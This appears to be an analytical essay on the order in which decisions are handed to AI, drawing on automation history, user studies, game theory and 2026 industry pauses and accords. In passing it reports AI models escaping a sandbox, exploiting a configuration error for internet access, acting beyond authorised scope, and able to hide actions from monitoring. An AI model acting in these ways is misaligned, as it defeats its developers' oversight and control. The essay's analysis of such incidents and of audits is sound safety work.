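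Checks that are each sound can also lead to a wrong or badly overconfident conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If people start at even odds and each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe, ten independent papers raise them to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If all ten depend on a shared assumption, they might together provide little more evidence than one paper, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

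The same problem limits debate. Debate works best when a claim reduces to a chain of deductive steps, but judging a new AI system means combining many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, and scoring the experiments by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read but would depend on the first agent's choice of what mattered.

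In research described by Anthropic, teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents. A company that has checked each agent separately therefore still needs to check the team.

### Which of the three decisions moves?

The earlier verifiability scores, out of 10, give a rough estimate of how much easier these tools could make each decision to check. The improvements are illustrative.

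| Decision | Before | With AI-built checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | 8 | 9 | A second model checks photographs and records, and the catch rate rises from 95% to 99% |
| Code change covered by tests | 9 | 10 | New tests catch at least 99% of planted faults |
| Ten-year research programme | 1 | 2 | A critic halves the $5,000 cost of a review |

AI's checkable work adds little to the refund and the tested code change, which were already easy to check. It helps far more with a code change that has no tests. Without tests, someone has to read the change, and a missed fault might surface weeks later. AI can write the tests, and planting faults in the code can show which ones those tests catch. For a small critical part, such as a payment calculation, a formal proof may cover every possible input. The team must still decide what the software should do, but it may be able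 to delegate the change itself to AI much sooner.

For the research programme, only the cost of review improves, and that is the least important of the five measures. Halving it raises the expected value of delegation from −$36,000 to −$33,500. The programme still scores zero on the other four, and nobody can measure a critic's catch rate without examples of choices known to be right or wrong.

The methods also stop working at the same point. A proof needs a formal statement and a test needs an expected result, and nobody has either for "worth ten years of work". Debate can expose a false claim about a past experiment, but the judge must still decide which field is more promising, and experts have often been wrong about that. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, without good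 evidence. They class steering a body of research as a task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The mathematics manuscripts suggest a way to divide the work. AI could check the proofs and statistics in each proposal, rerun the main earlier experiments where that is cheap, and look for flaws in the budget. The institute could delegate many of these checks, but people would still choose which questions deserve the money. According to Infobae, some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about it. If they are right, AI may already be starting to choose the questions in a field where the answers are unusually easy to check.

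The institute could also make part of its choice checkable by asking AI to state, before the vote, what results to expect from each programme in its first two years. A programme whose early predictions failed would look doubtful after two years instead of ten. This wouldn't help with programmes that aren't expected to produce results until their eighth year, and a rule that favoured early predictions would put them at a disadvantage even if they were the best.

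## In what order have decisions actually been automated?

Machines were making decisions long before large language models existed. Several of the earliest cases were matters of life and death, so organisations do not naturally follow the graduated order, which starts with decisions that are minor, checkable and easy to undo. The order is easier to see within a single field, where people usually extended a machine's authority from easier cases to harder ones.

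### Six decisions that machines took over

The dates below mark first real use, not general adoption, and the ratings are rough judgements.

| Decision | Machine received authority | Stakes | Verifiability | Reversibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a nuclear reactor | 1942 | Very high if a needed shutdown doesn't happen, low if the shutdown is needless | High: a reading either passes the limit or doesn't | High: operators can restart | An accident can outrun the operators |
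| Granting small consumer loans | Late 1950s | Low per loan | Medium: defaults take months or years to appear, and refusals have no known outcome | Partial: the lender can stop further credit | Volume and cost |
| Landing an airliner | 1965 with passengers; 1968 approval for fog | Very high | High: instruments measure every touchdown | High until the last seconds, then none | Pilots can't see the runway in fog |
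| Shocking a heart back into rhythm | 1980 | Very high | High: the rhythm recovers within seconds or doesn't | None, though patients normally survive a needless shock | Death follows within minutes |
| Steering away from another aircraft | 1990 | Very high | High: radar records show how close the aircraft came | High for a change of height, none for a collision | Seconds to act |
| Placing trades | Gradually, from the 1980s | Low per order, high in total | Medium: prices are visible at once, but a good strategy is harder to recognise | Low: traders can only trade the other way | Speed and volume |

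Lending comes closest to the graduated order. Credit scoring, which ranks applicants by a statistical formula, began in the credit departments of large American stores and in finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Most of the largest banks and card issuers used it by the end of the 1970s. It later spread to mortgages and small-business loans, but in 2007 people still judged multimillion-dollar loans to larger companies. In testimony to Congress, Staten (2008) said the shift from manual to automated decisions had taken place over the previous 25 years. The dates may differ because lenders can consult scores for years before using them to decide applications automatically.

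Lenders may have kept people deciding on the largest loans because of the stakes, but they also lacked the data to automate those decisions. The Federal Reserve reports a traditional rule of thumb that a scoring model needs at least 1,500 past defaults to learn from. If 2% of small loans default, a lender needs 75,000 small loans to reach that number. A bank that makes 200 large business loans a year, of which 1% default, would need 750 years. Large loans also differ so much from one another that a standard formula suits them badly. Cost also favored automating small loans first, because a scoring model is expensive to develop but costs little more to run on a few million applications than on a few hundred.

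Automatic landing was never a low-stakes decision, but airlines first used it in conditions where pilots could check it. Engineers working for the British government demonstrated a complete system in 1950. Airlines wanted it for fog, but the first automatic landing with passengers, on a flight from Paris to London in June 1965, came three years before any airliner was approved to land automatically in dense fog. In November 1965 the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that the airline used the equipment only within certain limits of visibility and that full approval needed more research (Hansard, 1965). Crews of another airliner, the VC10, made automatic landings in good visibility on scheduled flights to gain experience with the system, according to *The Necessity for All Weather Operations*. A crash would have been as deadly on a clear day as in fog, but on a clear day the pilot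 could see a mistake developing and take over.

The engineers also automated landing in stages. In early commercial trials, the autopilot only raised the nose just before touchdown, while a pilot kept the aircraft in line with the runway. The autopilot then took over control of the engines. As radio guidance from the ground improved, crews let the autopilot steer for longer, until it could land the aircraft by itself.

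Regulators wanted no more than one accident in ten million landings. The Trident, the airliner that made the 1965 flight, had completed about 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980. Even with no accident among them, that record would show only that the rate was below about one in 17,000. The engineers therefore relied partly on the design. The Trident had three separate autopilot channels, and if one disagreed with the other two, they outvoted and disconnected it. If each channel fails independently with probability *q* during a landing, the chance that at least two fail is about

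3*q*².

A *q* of one in 5,500 meets the target, and engineers can measure a rate that low in tests. The calculation fails if the channels share a fault, so the Trident's designers gave them no common parts.

### Commands that outrank an air traffic controller

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) reads signals from nearby aircraft and calculates how many seconds remain before their closest approach. If a collision threatens, it commands the pilot to climb or descend. The FAA introduced it in stages. In 1982 an airline flew a prototype for about 900 hours on ordinary flights with the displays hidden from the pilots, so that observers could judge its advice without anyone acting on it. In 1987 pilots flew about 1,200 more hours in which they could see the commands and follow them. A 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, led Congress to make the system compulsory, and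 routine service began in June 1990.

When TCAS II commands a manoeuvre, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and is expected to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Pilots may decline if it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. On the ten-level scale the command is only a suggestion, so it falls within the FAA's later limit on automating risky and uncertain tasks. But pilots who ignore a command take on responsibility for avoiding the collision, and FAA guidance is to follow the command if it contradicts a controller on the ground.

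It was therefore mainly the controller who lost authority. This matters because when two aircraft both carry TCAS II, their systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when its TCAS commanded a climb. The other crew followed its TCAS command to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Keeping a person in charge of a grave decision can make it more dangerous if that person has less complete information and the machines rely on each other.

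The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS II would cut near collisions by more than 90%, although it would cause some that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Aviation authorities accepted these because the system would prevent many more.

### Grave decisions with a cheap mistake

Reactors and defibrillators look like exceptions to the graduated order, since machines had authority over both from the start. When Enrico Fermi's team first started a nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, one of its safety rods was set to drop in automatically if the radiation passed a chosen level. The rod dropped that morning because someone had set the level too low. The mistake did little harm, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

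The automatic rod could stop the reaction, but the physicists decided when to restart it. Failing to stop the reactor in a real emergency would have been far worse than shutting it down needlessly, but the team could still stop it by hand. Delegating the shutdown decision to the rod therefore mainly added the risk of a false alarm.

This also explains why a crude rule was good enough. If a needless shutdown costs *h* and an accident costs *L*, shutting down is worthwhile whenever the probability of an accident is above

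*h* / (*h* + *L*).

If a shutdown cost $1 million and an accident cost $1 billion, to use invented figures, a shutdown would be worthwhile when the chance of an accident was above about 0.1%. Following a machine's shutdown signals could therefore be justified even if about 999 in 1,000 were false alarms.

Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a person in 1980. The device monitors the heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes chaotic. It does not wait for a doctor's approval, because each minute without a shock sharply lowers the chance of survival. The first patients had already survived cardiac arrest and were likely to have another, so they had the most to gain from the device. Doctors offered it to people at lower risk only after later trials, which is the reverse of the graduated order.

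False alarms can still do harm. A needless shock is painful and can, rarely, set off a dangerous heart rhythm. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the FAA and the airlines rejected earlier collision-avoidance systems that had worked in staged tests, because they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. Automatic landing has no similarly minor error once the aircraft is close to the ground, which may be one reason it took 15 years to go from demonstration to carrying passengers.

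An organisation could apply the same asymmetry to AI agents. A shop might let an agent put a suspicious refund on hold before it lets the agent pay refunds, and a software team might let an agent stop a release but not start one. Stopping is the safer decision to hand over only if it does little harm, and an agent that froze thousands of honest customers' accounts would do real harm.

### Which explanation fits?

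Early automation has five common explanations: the stakes were low, the decisions were numerous, the rule was clear, there was plenty of data, or a person had too little time to act.

| Explanation | Reactor | Loans | Landing | Defibrillator | Collision | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes per decision | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large volume | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
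| Clear rule | Yes | No: a statistical score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Plentiful data beforehand | No | Yes | From test flights | No | From simulations | Yes |
| Too little time for a person | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Often |

No single reason covers all six cases. Loans and trades were automated because they were small and numerous, although the losses at Knight Capital and in the Flash Crash showed how quickly small orders can add up. Reactor shutdowns, defibrillator shocks and collision-avoidance commands were automated because a clear rule existed and a person would probably act too late. Landing fits neither group well, because the pilot had time to act but couldn't see.

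People decided poorly when a decision was urgent or had to be made in fog, so there was more to gain from delegating it. The three criteria of stakes, verifiability and reversibility leave out this gain. Low stakes do little to explain which fields were automated first, and the gravest decisions were automated because the gain over human judgement was large.

Verifiability explains the order better than stakes do. Engineers could test a shutdown rod or a landing system many times before relying on it, and they learned within seconds whether it had worked. Loans take longer to judge, but a lender could try a formula on old loans whose outcomes it already knew. Verifiability wasn't enough in the Robodebt scheme, because officials didn't check the debts.

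These six cases are a biased sample because they are well known and mostly successful, and they leave out decisions that people tried and failed to automate. Stakes might matter more in a larger sample. Reversibility is also hard to rate consistently, because a landing or a shock can't be undone, but the system's designers could withdraw it at any time.

A $40 refund resembles a small loan, but a ten-year research programme resembles none of the six, because the institute has months to decide and has no clear rule or stock of past examples to go by. The history therefore offers no precedent for delegating it, and the usual reason for giving machines high-stakes decisions, that people are too slow, doesn't apply.

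### What people bring to a chatbot

Individuals now decide many times a day what to hand to AI. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A model in Anthropic's analysis tool read each conversation and rated the task by how hard its outcome would be to undo, how many people outside would see it, and how much harm a mistake would do. The rating did not include how easily the outcome could be checked.

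About a third of the conversations contained no task to rate. Among the rest, the model rated 20% as having no lasting consequences, 24% as moderate, 44% as consequential and 12% as high-stakes. The high-stakes group, which includes regulatory filings and contracts, makes up about 8% of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average rating, and about a quarter of its conversations were high-stakes. School and university coursework had the lowest average rating.

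People don't bring mostly trivial tasks to AI, as they would if they followed the graduated order strictly, but they do seem to take more care as the stakes rise. Users took the output without changing it in 21% of conversations about the least serious tasks and 13% of those about the most serious, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. Part of the difference may come from the type of work, since someone who asks for a file in another format has nothing to rewrite.

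The pattern changes for high-stakes tasks, where users reworked the output substantially in 52% of conversations, compared with 60% for consequential tasks. The share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most, but they also describe these users as examining the output most closely. Either could be true, because a user who asks why a contract contains a clause may be testing the answer or simply accepting Claude's explanation of its own work.

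In 72% of conversations the person led and the AI assisted, while in 18% the AI worked with little or no human input. The AI-led share was 59% for making presentation slides and 53% for converting documents, where users can quickly spot and fix a mistake, but only 5% for personal medical guidance. It was also only 4% for fixing household electronics, although the stakes are usually low, probably because a chatbot can't do physical steps such as unplugging a router, so the person has to do most of the work.

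These data do not measure delegation, because someone who drafts a contract with Claude still decides whether to sign it. They also cover only consumer chat, not Anthropic's coding and office agents, which act on users' behalf. Few of the agent actions in Anthropic's earlier sample appeared irreversible, so people may be asking for advice on serious matters but mostly handing over actions they can undo.

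The ratings may also be unreliable. The researchers were independent of Anthropic, but they saw only grouped results and couldn't check any rating against a real Claude.ai conversation. For each type of rating, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another collection. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers revised the model's instructions until all ten matched. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the sample was small and the researchers had tuned the instructions on it. The broad difference between coursework and legal advice is probably real, but a gap of a few percentage points may not be.

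### When the agent sends the email

The experiment in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closer to delegation because the agent could act. Twenty computer-science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

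| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit and check that nothing is missing | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

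Only the email stood out, because all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without a confirmation step, even though the task was to have it sent. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail". Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good but regretted that the agent had acted on its own, a reaction Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret".

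They conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and suggest that people do so when an action is irreversible and visible to outsiders. But their list of tasks also labels the submission check as irreversible, and the students were relaxed about it. The clearer difference is that the agent only identified the right file for the student to submit, whereas it sent the email itself. The students seem to have separated advice from action, as the definition of delegation does.

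Other explanations are possible. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the first task in which the agent did something that other people could see. Students also rated the email the least successful task, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so lower trust may partly reflect poorer work. The students were probably less cautious than they would have been with a real professor, because the documents were invented and the agent used a test email account.

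The students later agreed in general that such an agent suits low-stakes tasks better than high-stakes ones (an average of 4.05 out of 5), but their ratings of the individual tasks didn't follow that principle. A company that asked its staff which decisions they would hand to an agent might therefore get an answer based on stakes, then find that in practice they minded an agent acting without showing them first.

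## Can the order hold under competition?

When a company's most valuable decisions are also the hardest to check, it may hand them to AI early even if it thinks they should come last, because it could otherwise lose customers to a rival that hands them over first.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two software companies each choose whether to keep to the order or skip ahead by letting AI decide what to build before anyone knows how well it does so. The table gives invented figures for their annual profits, in millions of dollars.

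| | Firm B keeps to the order | Firm B skips ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps to the order** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **Firm A skips ahead** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B keeps to the order, A earns 5 by skipping and 3 by keeping. If B skips, A earns 2 by skipping and 1 by keeping. Skipping is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept to the order. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

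Suppose a firm that skips has to pay for the harm its AI does, at an average cost of 2.5. A firm that skips alone then earns 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping to the order. If both skip, each loses 0.5, while a firm that keeps to the order when its rival skips earns 1. Keeping to the order is therefore better whatever the rival does, as it is at any average cost above 2. At a cost of 1.5, skipping is better only if the rival keeps to the order, so one of the two will probably skip.

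### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that everyone can see who skipped. Outsiders often can't, because a company can have a person sign decisions that its AI has in effect made. If victims and courts trace only half of the harm to the firm that caused it, the average cost of skipping falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and a firm again gains by skipping alone. They would have to trace more than 80% of it to keep both firms following the order.

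It also leaves out everyone except the two firms. When only one firm skips, their joint profit stays at 6, so the skipper gains exactly what its rival loses. But if each firm that skips does 2.5 of harm to other people, the total for everyone falls to 3.5 when one skips and to −1 when both do. Such harm is already happening on a small scale. The Hugging Face break-in hit a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

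Most firms also compete for years, so they can punish each other. Suppose each firm keeps to the order until the other skips, and then skips every year after that. A firm that skips first gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. It does better by keeping to the order if it values next year's profit at least two thirds as much as this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to about 82%, so quick detection can keep firms to the order without a fine.

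Punishment fails if the first firm to skip wins the market permanently, because there are no later years in which to punish it. AI companies worry about a similar risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones and a small lead could grow quickly.

### Signs of pressure

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms that expand agents before seeing an effect on profit may fear falling behind, but they may be making an ordinary investment that takes time to pay off.

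Anthropic's change of policy is more direct evidence. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the game, this corresponds to a firm that keeps to the order only while it can do so without risking first place.

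Fast opponents can also force people to give up human approval, even when they value it. The American Phalanx gun, which has defended warships since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor may have only seconds to respond. In financial markets, a trader who stops to approve each order loses the price to a faster program.

Pressure can come from inside a company too. At the software company whose technology chief wanted twice as many code changes per engineer, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. *HAIF* describes an "adoption paradox" that would explain this. As AI improves, managers with deadlines find it harder to justify spending time checking it, even though its mistakes would do more damage. Bara hasn't tested the idea in the field.

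A company that wants to slow down may still speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that researchers from METR, which Anthropic invited to examine its internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but expects the pace to rise further by default. Better tools would speed up a monopoly too, so faster progress alone doesn't prove competitive pressure. Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published report, partly because it was commercially sensitive and partly because it might show others how to go faster.

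### Pauses, pledges and an accord

Some firms have nevertheless stopped temporarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed test environment. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Also in September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

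A pause of this kind is blunter than the graduated order because it stops both checkable and uncheckable work. Still, OpenAI took back work it had already given to its agents while its rivals carried on, which the one-round game predicts no firm would do. But both pauses followed an incident in which a model had broken out of its limits, so they show that a firm will stop after such an incident, not whether it would have waited before one.

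In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

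On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They promised internal controls on their models, a team to test those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

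A promise without a penalty doesn't change the payoffs in the game, but it can help in a repeated game if breaking it is easy to see. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether its controls work, because the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

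Anthropic went further in November. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said no incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also introduced a trial rule that staff must wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. This rule comes closest to the graduated order because it delays one kind of delegation, in which a mistake could pass into every later model.

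If Anthropic is working twice as fast as last year, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks then. But smaller experiments have continued, which will recover some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The company had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford to wait more easily than most.

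OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Anthropic's. It describes the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage and argues that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether others are keeping to similar standards. OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would concern whether people can still oversee what the models do.

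Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. Its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore exceed a limit without its rivals being able to show it.

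Amodei instead proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop its successor, and let regulators block dangerous models. Eleven weeks after his first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

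### What could hold the order in place?

Liability changes firms' incentives most directly, but only if they expect to pay. Knight Capital had to bear its own trading losses and still didn't check its eighth server, because nobody there expected the mistake. The prospect of a fine would have made little difference. Baker Botts reports that the US government's AI task force is still considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, so firms can't easily estimate what skipping ahead in the order would cost them.

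Liability is also weakest where the stakes are highest. Suppose the average cost of 2.5 comes from a 10% chance of causing 25 in harm. A firm with assets of 8 can't pay more than 8, so its average cost is 0.8. It would earn 4.2 by skipping if its rival kept to the order and 1.2 if its rival skipped too, compared with 3 and 1 for keeping to the order, so skipping is again the better choice in both cases. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants to keep existing liability but doesn't think it can ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and disagrees with much of Amodei's essay, agrees with him on this.

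Insurance could deal with the problem of firms that can't pay. A small company that has to insure itself for 25 would pay a premium of at least 2.5, before any accident happens. But if the insurer can't see which firms have skipped ahead, it has to charge every firm the same premium, and a firm then gains as much from skipping ahead as it would without insurance. An insurer would therefore need its own checks, such as limits on what a client's agents may spend. Insurance for AI agents is too new to show whether insurers will ask for such limits or whether clients will accept them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rated the risk of one failure hitting many clients as low or manageable today, which suggests that insurers don't yet have a strong reason to be strict.

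The evidence for audits is better. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses the company had missed. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Audits can also help rivals notice sooner that a firm has skipped ahead in the order. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any pledge to slow down.

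But auditors compete too. A careful audit takes longer and finds more faults, so a company may prefer a quick one. The commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from careless ones who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the incentive that worries her is the same as in the two-firm game, with auditors in place of software companies.

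Regulation can hold an order in place because it binds rivals at the same time. Airlines couldn't use automatic landing in dense fog, where it was most valuable to them, until regulators had approved the aircraft for it, so none could gain by skipping that step. Aviation regulators could see whether an aircraft had landed in fog, but a regulator of AI would have the harder task of finding out whether a company's directors or its software had chosen its strategy.

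Rules can also favour large firms. According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb fixed costs that would burden small ones. A $2 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $10 million. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A rule could reduce the burden by applying only to firms above a certain size or to decisions above a certain level of harm.

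Felstead (2026) warns in Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from pausing together, even if each could verify that the others had stopped. Agreements to hold back a product are legally suspect because rivals have often used them to keep prices up. Amodei therefore suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, and warns that any deal with authoritarian governments must account for the possibility of secret cheating, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

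Customers and staff can reward caution directly. Amodei says that whenever a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in. Customers also want speed, which was part of One NZ's reason for letting its agents change customers' plans. A shop that takes three days to approve refunds may lose customers to one whose agent pays at once.

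### Who loses by waiting

Even if firms keep to the order, it can do harm. If AI makes a type of decision better than people do, delaying the handover harms everyone whom a person fails in the meantime. Amodei himself makes the general point about delay in his September essay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His example concerns slow research rather than withheld decisions, but the reasoning applies to both.

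Suppose a hospital group makes 100,000 treatment decisions a year. Its doctors get 5% of them wrong, an AI would get 4% wrong, and one mistake in 50 kills a patient. Leaving the decisions with doctors then leads to 20 more deaths a year. Nobody can tell which patients the AI would have saved, but a patient whom the AI harms can be identified and may sue. Liability and publicity therefore push a hospital towards waiting too long, and a competitor willing to move first may benefit its patients.

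But the hospital doesn't know the AI's error rate in advance. If there is a one-in-three chance that the true rate is 7%, the expected gain from handing over every decision now is zero, because a one-in-three chance of 40 extra deaths a year cancels out a two-in-three chance of saving 20 lives. The hospital could instead give the AI 5% of the decisions, or 1,000 in about ten weeks. It would then expect about 40 mistakes if the AI is good and 70 if it isn't, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. If the AI is good, the ten-week trial will have led to about four more deaths than handing over every decision immediately, compared with 20 for a year's delay.

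Here, following the order does little harm because the trial is short. If doctors needed ten years to find out whether a treatment had been right, a trial would lead to about 200 more deaths, and many people would reasonably prefer to act on weaker evidence. The argument for moving faster is therefore strongest when AI is probably better than people but proof will take a long time. A hospital could then look for earlier signs, such as whether a tumour has shrunk after three months, although the AI might learn to favour treatments that shrink tumours without prolonging lives.

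### Skipping on merit and skipping out of fear

A firm may skip ahead because it expects a better result even after counting the AI's mistakes, or because it expects a worse one but fears that a rival will get there first. The research institute can tell which reason would apply to it from its earlier figures, where letting AI choose its programme was worth −$36,000. Suppose that a rival institute faces the same choice and a funder has $100,000 to give. The funder splits the money equally if both institutes do the same thing, and gives it all to the one that skips ahead if only one does.

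| | If neither skips | If one skips alone | If the other skips alone | If both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's choice is worth −$36,000 | $50,000 | $64,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| AI's choice is worth $114,000 | $50,000 | $214,000 | $0 | $164,000 |

In both rows, each institute does better by skipping, whatever the other does. The last column shows the result when both skip. With the unfavourable figure, each ends up $36,000 worse off than if neither had skipped, because the grant only moves money between them. With the favourable figure, each ends up $114,000 better off, and a rule against skipping would prevent that gain. A firm can therefore ask itself whether it would still want to skip ahead if every rival did the same. If it wouldn't, it is acting out of fear and should welcome a rule that binds every firm, including itself.

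The same test applies to countries. Amodei argues against stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is a reason of the second kind. Mowshowitz objects that when a careful company races to stay ahead, it encourages others to race too. Both may be partly right, since a rival's progress can be a real danger and also a response to one's own.

Sacks's suspicion may still explain why AI companies ask for regulation, because a large firm may favour a rule that hurts smaller rivals more than itself. The fixed cost of an audit is a heavier burden for small firms, whereas a 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successor most affects the companies whose models are already good enough to help. Amodei's waiting period is therefore harder to explain as capture than his audits are.
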